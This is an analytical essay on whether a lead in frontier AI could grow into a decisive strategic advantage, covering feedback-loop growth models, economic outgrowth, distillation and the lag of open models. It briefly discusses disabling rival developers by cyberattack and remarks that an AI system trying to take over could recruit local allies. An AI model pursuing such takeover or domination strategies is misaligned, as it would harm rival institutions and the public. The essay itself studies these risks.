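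To explain how one project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo imagines that every project can use all published ideas but keeps some of its own secret. The project with the most secrets leads, even if the rest of the world produces far more ideas, because it can also use the ideas others publish. He expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early in takeoff, relying on money from investors or governments while they keep their discoveries secret. Spies would not necessarily close the gap. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way at more than 30 percent.

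Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead in secret ideas is different from a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals could rediscover 100 a year, it is a year ahead. If the rivals start to work ten times faster, the same 100 secrets keep it ahead for only about five weeks. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research is like that wind because it speeds up both the leader and its rivals.

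The correction weakens his case but does not settle the matter. One commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. On that view, the share of progress that the leader keeps to itself matters most. Suppose takeoff packs a hundred years of industrial-era progress into a few years. A leader that alone holds a tenth of that progress is ten industrial years ahead, and it would have to hold 30 percent to be thirty years ahead. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate.

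Others expect even shorter leads to be enough. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. They also quote an Anthropic investor pitch claiming that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It is too early to rule that out, but open models have kept up so far.

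### How much a leader can do in four months

In a close race, the leader may not have time to use its advantage. If training a better model takes three to six months, a developer with a four-month lead is about one generation ahead of its nearest rival. If each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last on some relevant measure, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as its rival, which may be far too little to disable it. If a generation took only two weeks, the same lead would allow eight of them, and the leader would be about 26 times as capable. A short lead is therefore most dangerous when each improvement takes much less time than the lead.

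Better tools around a model, or more copies of it running at once, can improve a system within days without more training. AI might also find ways to shorten training. But new chips and power stations still take months or years to build, so they would not help much during a four-month lead.

The leader also has to use its better model to disable its rivals, and some methods are far too slow. Winning elections or buying up a rival's suppliers would usually take years. Preparing a biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks or months, and the disease could spread back to the attacker. A cyberattack is the most plausible method within four months. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only hours to take over AISI's simulated network, but nobody was defending it. A leading AI developer that expected an attack would be much harder to disable, and its own good models would help protect it. A single winner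 therefore seems unlikely in a race this close unless AI research speeds up greatly or rivals leave their systems badly protected.

### What if the rival recovers?

The model's weakest assumption is that a successful attack disables a rival for good. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein took it from cybersecurity and accept that it fits conventional war poorly. They also treat the contest as a single encounter.

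The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945. In a discussion of Bostrom's book that Katja Grace hosted, one participant suggested that the country could have used them to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe.

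Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. These wars show how difficult it is to govern a hostile country, but a leader in AI might only need to stop its rivals from running large data centres, which could be much easier than governing them.

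Some attacks have ended a rival for good. Cortés and Pizarro conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Other participants in the discussion pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies were major reasons for these victories. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system trying to take over could find local allies too.

We can extend the model to attacks that do only temporary damage. Suppose an attack puts a rival out of action for R months, after which the rival starts on a defence again. The leader can keep it down only if its next attack takes less time than the recovery and the defence together:

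time to next attack < R + D

This is the original condition with recovery time in place of the lag. If the rival recovers in three months and needs one more month to defend itself, the leader has to attack again within four months, and keep doing so. The rival may also learn from each attack which weaknesses to fix. But the leader can use the delay to get further ahead, or to put its own inspectors in the rival's data centres.

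R depends on what the attack destroys. A rival with a clean backup could restore deleted model weights within days, but replacing a hundred thousand wrecked chips could take a year or more, especially if the attacker controls the supply. An attack is therefore most likely to disable a rival for long if it destroys hardware.

### What open release changes

Open release helps followers by shortening their lag, because they can download a capable model instead of training one. It also lets them start strengthening their networks before they have frontier models of their own. Deleting a rival's models becomes less useful, since the rival can download the published ones again, though open release does not replace destroyed chips.

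However, publishing a model reveals nothing about the models that other developers keep secret. Suppose the best open model is four months behind the best model on sale, which is three months behind the leading developer's secret model. The open model is then seven months behind the secret one. A follower that needs a month to defend itself survives only if an attack takes more than eight months, but it may believe that five is enough because it knows only about the four-month lag. The leader can also download its rivals' open models, so it has their published ideas as well as its own secrets, as in Kokotajlo's account.

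Secrecy also affects which developers know how far ahead or behind they are. A secretive leader can test its model against every open one and measure its lead, but the developers of the open models cannot run the same test. The leader may hesitate to attack if it fears that another secretive developer is further ahead, and it cannot learn about such a developer by testing open models. Outside inspection of unreleased models would help followers judge how far behind they are. But if the leader learned from the inspections that it had no hidden rival, it could lose one of its reasons for restraint.

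A shorter lag also leaves the leader less time for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a year's lead, it can stop to do that work and still be ahead, but with a four-month lead, it ends up two months behind a rival that did not stop. Open release shortens the lead, which makes it harder for a ruthless leader to disable everyone else but also takes away time that a careful leader might have used to slow down.

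## When growth turns a small lead into a large one

A four-month lead is worth more when progress is fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries of the last hundred years happen in ten, so that only about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. At the pace of real history, a country four months behind the United States in July 1945 would have nearly finished its own bomb. At ten times that pace, it would be forty months of progress behind. On the day of the American test, it would know only what physicists in real history knew in early 1942, before anyone had built a working reactor.

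AI could speed up research in this way if it takes over the work of improving AI. An actor with better AI would then also improve its AI faster, and its lead might grow even if it attacked no one.

### When the gap widens

Many models of takeoff start from an equation like this one:

dA/dt = kA^q

Here A is a holder's AI capability, the left side is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent q measures how strongly existing capability feeds further progress. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(q−1). If q is 1, all holders grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio between any two holders' capabilities stays the same. If q is below 1, the more capable holder grows at a lower percentage rate and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If q is above 1, the more capable holder grows at a higher percentage rate and the ratio rises.

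A follower on the same curve as the leader stays the same number of months behind, whatever the value of q. The table shows the leader's capability divided by that of a follower four months behind. This ratio starts at 1.2 in each case.

| Exponent | Start | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| q = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| q = 2 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

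When q is 2, the equation makes the leader's capability infinite in month 20. That can't happen in reality, but the gap widens a great deal before the equation breaks down. Hirshleifer's model of conflict has the same threshold at 1, since repeated victories enlarge a lead only if m is above 1, but here a lead can grow without any fighting.

### Where the exponent comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models arrive at a value for the exponent. They borrow an equation for the growth of technology from the economist Charles Jones:

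dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because adding researchers leads to some duplicated work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, q is 1 − β, which is below 1, so leads shrink.

If AI does the research, better AI also means more researchers. Suppose A measures how much AI labour a holder gets from each chip, and C is its number of chips. Then L = CA, and putting this into the equation gives:

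q = 1 + λ − β

So q is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, q is 1.2 and leads widen. If we swap the two values, q is 0.8 and leads shrink. Modest changes in λ and β can therefore reverse the prediction, and nobody has measured either of them well.

In equations of this form, capability reaches infinity by some definite date if q is above 1. Ord shows that growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. One example is dA/dt = A log(A), which might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. If two holders on that curve start with capabilities in a ratio of r, the ratio is r^(e^t) after t units of time. A ratio of 1.2 becomes 1.6 after one unit of time, 3.8 after two and 39 after three. A leader could therefore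 leave everyone else far behind even if its capability stayed finite.

### Why the widening may stop

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI keeps doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling halves the time until the next. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every cycle takes at least a month, only finitely many fit into any finite period, however large each improvement is.

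Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some cycles, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, take seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. He finds it plausible that progress will be exponential at human speed at first, accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, become exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off near some ceiling.

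The advantage from a four-month lead would change as growth sped up and then slowed. If capability doubles every eight months at human speed, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month at machine speed, the leader is 16 times as capable. Near the ceiling on capability, the follower catches up. A leader that wanted to dominate would have to use its advantage before then, unless the ceiling was higher for whoever had the most chips.

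For a small lead to become a large one, the acceleration also has to come from each holder's own AI. A speed-up that reaches everyone on the same day shortens the lag, as the wind does in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars.

Whether a gap is widening depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess computers, which have gained a roughly steady number of Elo rating points a year. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same steady gain is exponential growth in playing strength. A program rated 100 points above another should score about 64 percent against it, whether both are weak or superb. To judge a lead in AI, we would need to know what a given benchmark gap lets the leader do to its rivals, or do without them, which benchmarks do not measure.

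### Could one country outgrow the world?

The same mathematics may describe how economies grew for most of history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only about five hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. The loop ended around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year.

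AI that can replace human workers might restore the loop, because a country could turn its output into more workers. Most economists do not expect this. In a survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI, and they did not rate themselves as especially expert in forecasting that far ahead.

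Davidson later applied the loop to competition between countries, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He uses this equation for each country's output, where Y0 is its output at the start:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

When q is 2, output Y grows according to dY/dt = kY². If two countries start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, k is 0.001 and t is in years, the larger starts out growing at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent.

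| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller country stays eight years and four months behind. It never becomes poorer, and after sixteen years its output has almost tripled. Davidson finds this route to a decisive strategic advantage interesting because the larger country does not have to threaten anyone or break any international rule.

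He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it. Even with 93 percent of world output, the leader would not be dominant while the smaller country had nuclear missiles that the leader could not stop.

### Trade and foreign supplies

Countries that trade with each other can grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the other countries continued to trade among themselves, they would grow as an economy three times its size, and by the same equation the American share would fall to 10 percent in ten years. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

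He thinks the United States could plausibly pass this threshold if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A share of 25 percent cannot rise eightfold, but if American output went from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73 percent. The comparison is generous to the United States, because Britain started with a small share and most of the world had not begun to industrialise. A bloc could reach the threshold much more easily, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

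Dependence on foreign suppliers is a harder problem for a leader that wants to cut itself off. No country can make advanced chips alone. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, so a leader with 60 percent would still be on course to outgrow the rest. It could accept the loss, withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that kept its advantage. If economies were doubling every few weeks by then, the loss might amount to a few weeks of growth.

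But in his equation the growth rate depends on output, so cutting all output to a third makes everything take three times as long. The leader reaches 69 percent in year 30 instead of year 10, which gives the others twenty more years to respond. The conclusion also depends on who needs whose supplies, because the losses might be unequal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell only from 40 to 27, because they had ASML and TSMC, the others would outgrow the leader.

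### Can followers copy fast enough?

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection, since followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover. But to hold the ratio between the two economies steady, copying has to speed up as they grow. In the growth equation, the larger country starts out growing at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent, so copying has to add 2 percentage points to the smaller country's growth. Once both economies are ten times as large, they grow at 60 and 40 percent, and copying has to add 20 points.

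Davidson expects a lot of trade in AI by default because the leader's companies would want to sell abroad. AI can supply ideas and instructions, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI systems would probably show German workers how to build robots in German factories, so the new industry would grow in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. He thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort of this kind. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. In another, a small group seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run its economy. Unlike a democracy, that group might be willing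 to make its citizens poorer for a while.

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that humans would not get any faster at copying. If one country's AI is making progress at 100 times the normal rate, foreign engineers would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, since a project run by AI has few human employees who could reveal its secrets.

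Davidson answered that followers would also use AI to copy, so copying might speed up as much as discovery. The disagreement is mostly about how good the followers' AI would be. If it were nearly as good as the leader's, Davidson's answer would work. But Kokotajlo has in mind a leader six months ahead in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Davidson conceded that in such a case Germany, using Chinese AI six months behind the leader's, might well fail to catch up. For open-weight models, a four-month lag looks small today, but at 100 times the normal pace it would contain about 33 years of ordinary progress.

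### How small could the leader be?

Kokotajlo thought a leader might need far less than half of world output. He argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow everyone else if it began an intelligence explosion six months before they did and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He first supposed that Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power, but withdrew that example because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would soon catch up. He instead assumed that Israel had superintelligent AI and the United States would need another six months to get it. At 100 times the normal pace of progress, he thought, those six months would amount to a fifty-year lead in military technology.

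Whether this works depends largely on how quickly factories and robots can multiply. Both men accepted that a leader would win if it gained more than half of the useful physical capital within about six months. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent systems could develop radically new manufacturing in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent. Davidson doubted that a leader could do without established companies. ASML, for example, could refuse a poor offer and wait six months to deal with the follower. Kokotajlo answered that the leader might buy ASML, hack it or hire away its suppliers. His argument also assumes that there is no embargo, which would be an obvious response to a small country that had begun to overtake the world.

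Davidson considered an even smaller leader, a single company. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by being first to automate AI research and then buying most of the available chips. It would also need more physical capital than everyone else combined, and the world has about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion.

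This calculation leaves out growth elsewhere. If the rest of the world's capital doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion in those nine months, and the company would need a tenth month to overtake it. The company's own doubling time matters far more. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year in the period just after AI matches human ability. At that speed the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that he should have considered the more advanced AI that would exist after an intelligence explosion in software, which made the outcome more plausible to him. A company would at least find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals. But its government would have strong reasons to step in if it saw a private industrial power growing inside its borders.

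Space could make an economic lead last. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on the ground. If countries could claim this energy only in proportion to their economic output, a country with 60 percent of world output would keep the same share. But a leader that had temporarily reached 90 percent could claim 90 percent of the energy before the others caught up, and would still have it after technology levelled off. Davidson is unsure whether the first country to arrive could take much more than its share. If it could, the catching up that Ord's final phase allows would come too late to undo its lead.

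### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which was developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put less than 1 percent of its AI research at this level in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. AI at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

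Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. So the rise from 1 to 26 percent probably shows the direction of the change more reliably than its exact size.

The index also measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of progress. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, half of the work would have to take no time. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking results.

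Spending has a similar problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI use rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart shows heavy use, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive.

Public benchmarks do not settle the question either. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats the release of Claude Mythos Preview as the possible start of a faster trend, but a single large jump can also come from an unusually big training run or a lucky idea. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies can reveal the effect on AI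 development.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort improves the algorithms again. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another, and multiply the links together. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. Q is then above 1 as well, so this is also the point at which one developer's lead over an equally equipped rival begins to widen by itself.

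They measured capability with Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated from reports about engineers' productivity that the real figure had been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

Nine divided by fifteen is 0.6, so each round of improvement would be about 60 percent as large as the one before. An initial gain of 10 percent would lead to a further 6, then 3.6, and the total would level off at about 25 percent. On these figures, AI makes research considerably more productive without setting off a runaway. A difference between two developers' loops could still matter below the runaway threshold. If the leader's loop had a strength of 0.8 and its rival's 0.6, the same initial gain would eventually grow to 50 percent for the leader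 and 25 percent for the rival.

The estimate is very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), which tests how capable AI models are, two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the 9 percent figure has been rising.

Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why the loop in which AI speeds up AI research might weaken again. AI may help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by about half, and further progress on that process saves almost nothing more. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, after several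 prominent researchers remarked that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit. Experiments may be another bottleneck, because even a thousand AI researchers with excellent ideas would have to wait for chips to test them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

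AI might also become much better at improving algorithms but at little else. Progress is easiest to automate where a computer can check the result, such as whether new code runs faster. If only such tasks sped up, that would do little to build factories, so it would not by itself let a country outgrow the rest of the world. It might still help a leader break into its rivals' computers.

Money already creates another loop. A company with better models earns more, buys more chips and uses them to build even better models. This can widen a lead even if the research loop stays below its threshold. Free open models weaken the money loop to the extent that they take customers from the leader.

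Outsiders may not be able to tell when the threshold has been crossed. Ord points out that a few months of measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion, because progress that is speeding up now may slow down later, or vice versa. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the evidence now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A leader whose research had begun to accelerate could therefore know it months before its rivals did, while each month was adding more to its lead.

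## Copying and open release as forces that close the gap

Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in June 2026 Zhipu, now operating as Z.ai, published GLM-5.2, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts level with an OpenAI model from December 2025. Good research explains part of this, but followers also learn a great deal from the leaders.

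### How a capability spreads

The easiest way to acquire a capability is to download a model that has it. Developers also publish their methods, which others can reproduce. DeepSeek, for example, has published new algorithms for training and running models. But publication helps leaders too, since a company with ten times as many chips can use the same algorithms on all of them.

Followers can also reconstruct methods that nobody has published. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several developers had similar models within months. Knowing that a method works helps a great deal, because a rival can then invest in it with much less risk of failure. But a follower that understood a new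 method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months.

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer of open models, but others have moved from universities and smaller companies to the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. These moves may therefore help the leaders at least as much as the followers.

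A spy or thief can take things that no employee could memorize, such as chip designs or the weights themselves. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Weights can also leak without a spy. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Successful thefts usually stay secret, so nobody knows how much they have narrowed the gap.

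### Learning from a rival's answers

The most disputed channel is distillation, which here means training on another model's outputs. A follower buys access to a closed model, gives it a very large number of tasks, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the follower's model can learn methods it would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

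DeepSeek showed how well this can work by using its R1 model to train several smaller Qwen models. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) at a time.

| Model | MATH (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
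| Copy with 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy still does well on the easier mathematics test, but its score on the science questions is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill with very little compute, but a broad range of abilities needs a larger model.

Distilling R1, which means training another model on its output, takes about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Developers that distil still have to build practice environments in which their models learn from their own mistakes.

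*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the frontier. It also credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers and substantial computing power of their own. Sequoia expects enforcement to make copying slower and more expensive without ending it. A seller can close suspicious accounts, but it has to keep answering its customers' questions, and some of those customers may be copying its model.

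Distillation also lets rivals benefit from a developer's best model even if its weights stay secret. As long as the developer sells wide access to the model, others can use its outputs to train an open one.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This method favors open models because it counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations with resampled benchmark scores. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

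Mozilla used METR's time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could.

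In the same fit, the open models' horizon doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That forecast is poor if much of the faster growth comes from copying, because open models that caught up would have no better models to copy.

The estimated lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks comes from two kinds of test. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few such networks. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

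Other tests give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

Part of the difference may come from tests that developers can see in advance. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 42 and 78 percent. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, so GLM-5.2 may just be worse at that kind of work. But Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones.

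These lags also cover only closed models that open models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on a composite index, to a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points, and nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to reach that score. Counting models that developers keep to themselves would lengthen the lag further.

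However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Users can also get better results by combining several models. R Street's *Model Panic*, a think tank's case against restricting open weights, reports that two security firms used groups of older open models to get results comparable to those of Claude Mythos Preview on the same software. But the firms were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching without that knowledge.

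Open models seem to lag by six to eight months on unfamiliar work, rather than four. That may still be close enough for many purposes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### Where the gap settles

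A simple model shows how copying could hold a gap steady. Let G be the gap in points between the leader and its followers. The leader gains g points a year, and followers close the gap at a rate d:

change in G per year = g − d × G

Followers catch up faster when the gap is large, because they have more to copy. As the gap shrinks, they have less to copy and the leader pulls away again. The gap, G, stops changing when G = g/d, where g is the rate at which the leader's progress widens the gap and d is the fraction of the gap that followers close per unit of time.

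On Epoch's index, g has recently been about 15. If d is 3, meaning followers close about a quarter of the gap each month, the gap settles at 5 points, the same gap Mozilla read off the index on 1 September 2026. If d is 2, it settles at 7.5, close to the average of 8 that Epoch AI found for the first five months of the year.

| Leader's gain per year (g) | Closing rate (d) | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
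| 15 | 3 | 5 points | 4 months |
| 30 | 3 | 10 points | 4 months |
| 30 | 6 | 5 points | 2 months |
| 15 | 1 | 15 points | 12 months |

The lag is the gap divided by the leader's pace, which equals 1/d years. If the leader's pace doubles and d stays the same, the gap doubles from 5 points to 10, but the followers are still four months behind. To keep the gap at 5 points, followers would have to copy twice as fast.

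In the model, if a breakthrough suddenly adds 10 points to the gap, half of that addition disappears in about three months when d is 3, and in about eight months when d is 1.

A steady lag doesn't prove that copying is responsible, because two developers that each gain 15 points a year through their own research would also stay the same distance apart. A better test is whether the gap shrinks again after the leader jumps ahead. It did after o1, when several developers built reasoning models within months. The large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, is a newer test. AISI says it cannot predict from its GLM-5.2 results whether open models will repeat that jump, and GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months does not show that they have.

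d depends mainly on what developers choose to publish and sell. If they become more secretive, the gap will settle at a higher level.

### Who gains by publishing?

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival, or as little behind, as possible. A developer that publishes a model makes some progress because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and want to work for the developer. Its rivals also make progress by studying the model. A developer benefits from publishing if it gains more than its best rival does.

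Suppose three developers have 100, 90 and 60 points, and each would gain 5 points by publishing its model. If the weakest developer publishes, the leader learns little and gains perhaps 1 point. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36, so the weakest developer publishes. If the leader publishes, the second-place developer might gain 8 points. The leader's advantage would then fall from 10 points to 7, so the leader keeps its model closed. The leader would not mind helping the weakest developer, as long as that developer stayed in third place.

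Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are behind have the most reason to publish. They leave out economic and political details and acknowledge that small errors in the estimated gains can change the predictions. Still, their conclusion fits much of what developers have done. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a closed model. The open model scores 141 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Alibaba publishes hundreds of models but has withheld the weights of some of its strongest, including Qwen3-Max.

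Meta fits this pattern less well. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, even though it was about three points behind the best model then on sale. A developer may therefore stop publishing its models because it hopes to earn more from a closed one, even if it isn't in the lead. Meta reportedly still planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, and Mozilla notes that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, presumably a reference to Meta's Muse Glimmer. Baidu began releasing its models openly after DeepSeek published R1, and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason.

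### Why Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers are short of chips, which makes it hard for them to serve many users. If they publish a model, customers and cloud companies can run it on their own chips. Publishing also helps them win foreign users who cannot afford a closed model or do not want to depend on one.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that open release could bring China greater political influence, because governments and companies that build their services on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over one year.

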